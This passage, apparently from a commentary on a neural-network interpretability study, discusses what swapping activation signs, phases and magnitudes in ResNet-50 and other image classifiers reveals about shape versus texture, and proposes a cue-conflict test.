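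Part of this result follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose *A*'s activations are (3, −1, 2, −4) and *B*'s are (1, −4, 3, 2). Combining *A*'s magnitudes with *B*'s signs gives (3, −1, 2, 4), which has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to *B* and −0.07 to *A*. For long lists of numbers drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, these similarities average about 0.64 and 0. Swapping signs therefore tends to move the activations most of the way towards the donor's, whatever the network has learned.

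Yıldırım acknowledges that the swapped activations resemble the donor's, but argues that the change in the answer is what matters. Swapping the phases of the original pixels changed PRISM2D's and GFNet's answers only about 14% of the time, so the effect inside these networks isn't automatic. Replacing each picture's magnitudes with an average left accuracy nearly unchanged in those two networks and the transformer, while randomising the phases reduced it to about 2%.

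ResNet-50 behaves differently because ReLU outputs are never negative, so there are no opposite signs to swap. Averaging the magnitudes also reduced its accuracy almost to chance. The 88% figure comes from swapping signs just before the last ReLU in a block.

In ResNet-50, swapping the phases of feature maps near the second block moved the answer to the donor's class about 70% of the time, so spatial arrangement mattered there. This effect weakened in later blocks. Swapping only each feature map's average did almost nothing until the last few blocks, but just before the final pooling it moved the answer to the donor's class 93% of the time. The late onset of this effect is more informative than the 93% figure, which had to be about as high as the network's normal accuracy because pooling passes on only the averages.

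Averaging a feature map removes information about where a unit responded, but this is not necessarily a change from shape to texture. The average can still show that a unit for cat ears responded somewhere in the image.

Yıldırım links magnitude to texture and phase to shape, but calls this only a loose analogy when applied to signs. The link is incomplete even for true phases, because some of the statistics that Portilla and Simoncelli's method needs to copy textures depend on phase. The shape and texture within each swapped photograph also matched each other, so either cue could have been responsible when an answer followed the phase donor.

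Images that combine one object's shape with another's texture could test whether phase carries texture as well as shape. A tester could take an image of a cat with elephant skin and replace the phases of its activations with those from an image of a clock with bear fur. If phase carried only shape and magnitude only texture, the network should classify the result as "clock" or "elephant". Frequent classifications as "bear" would show that phase carries texture too.
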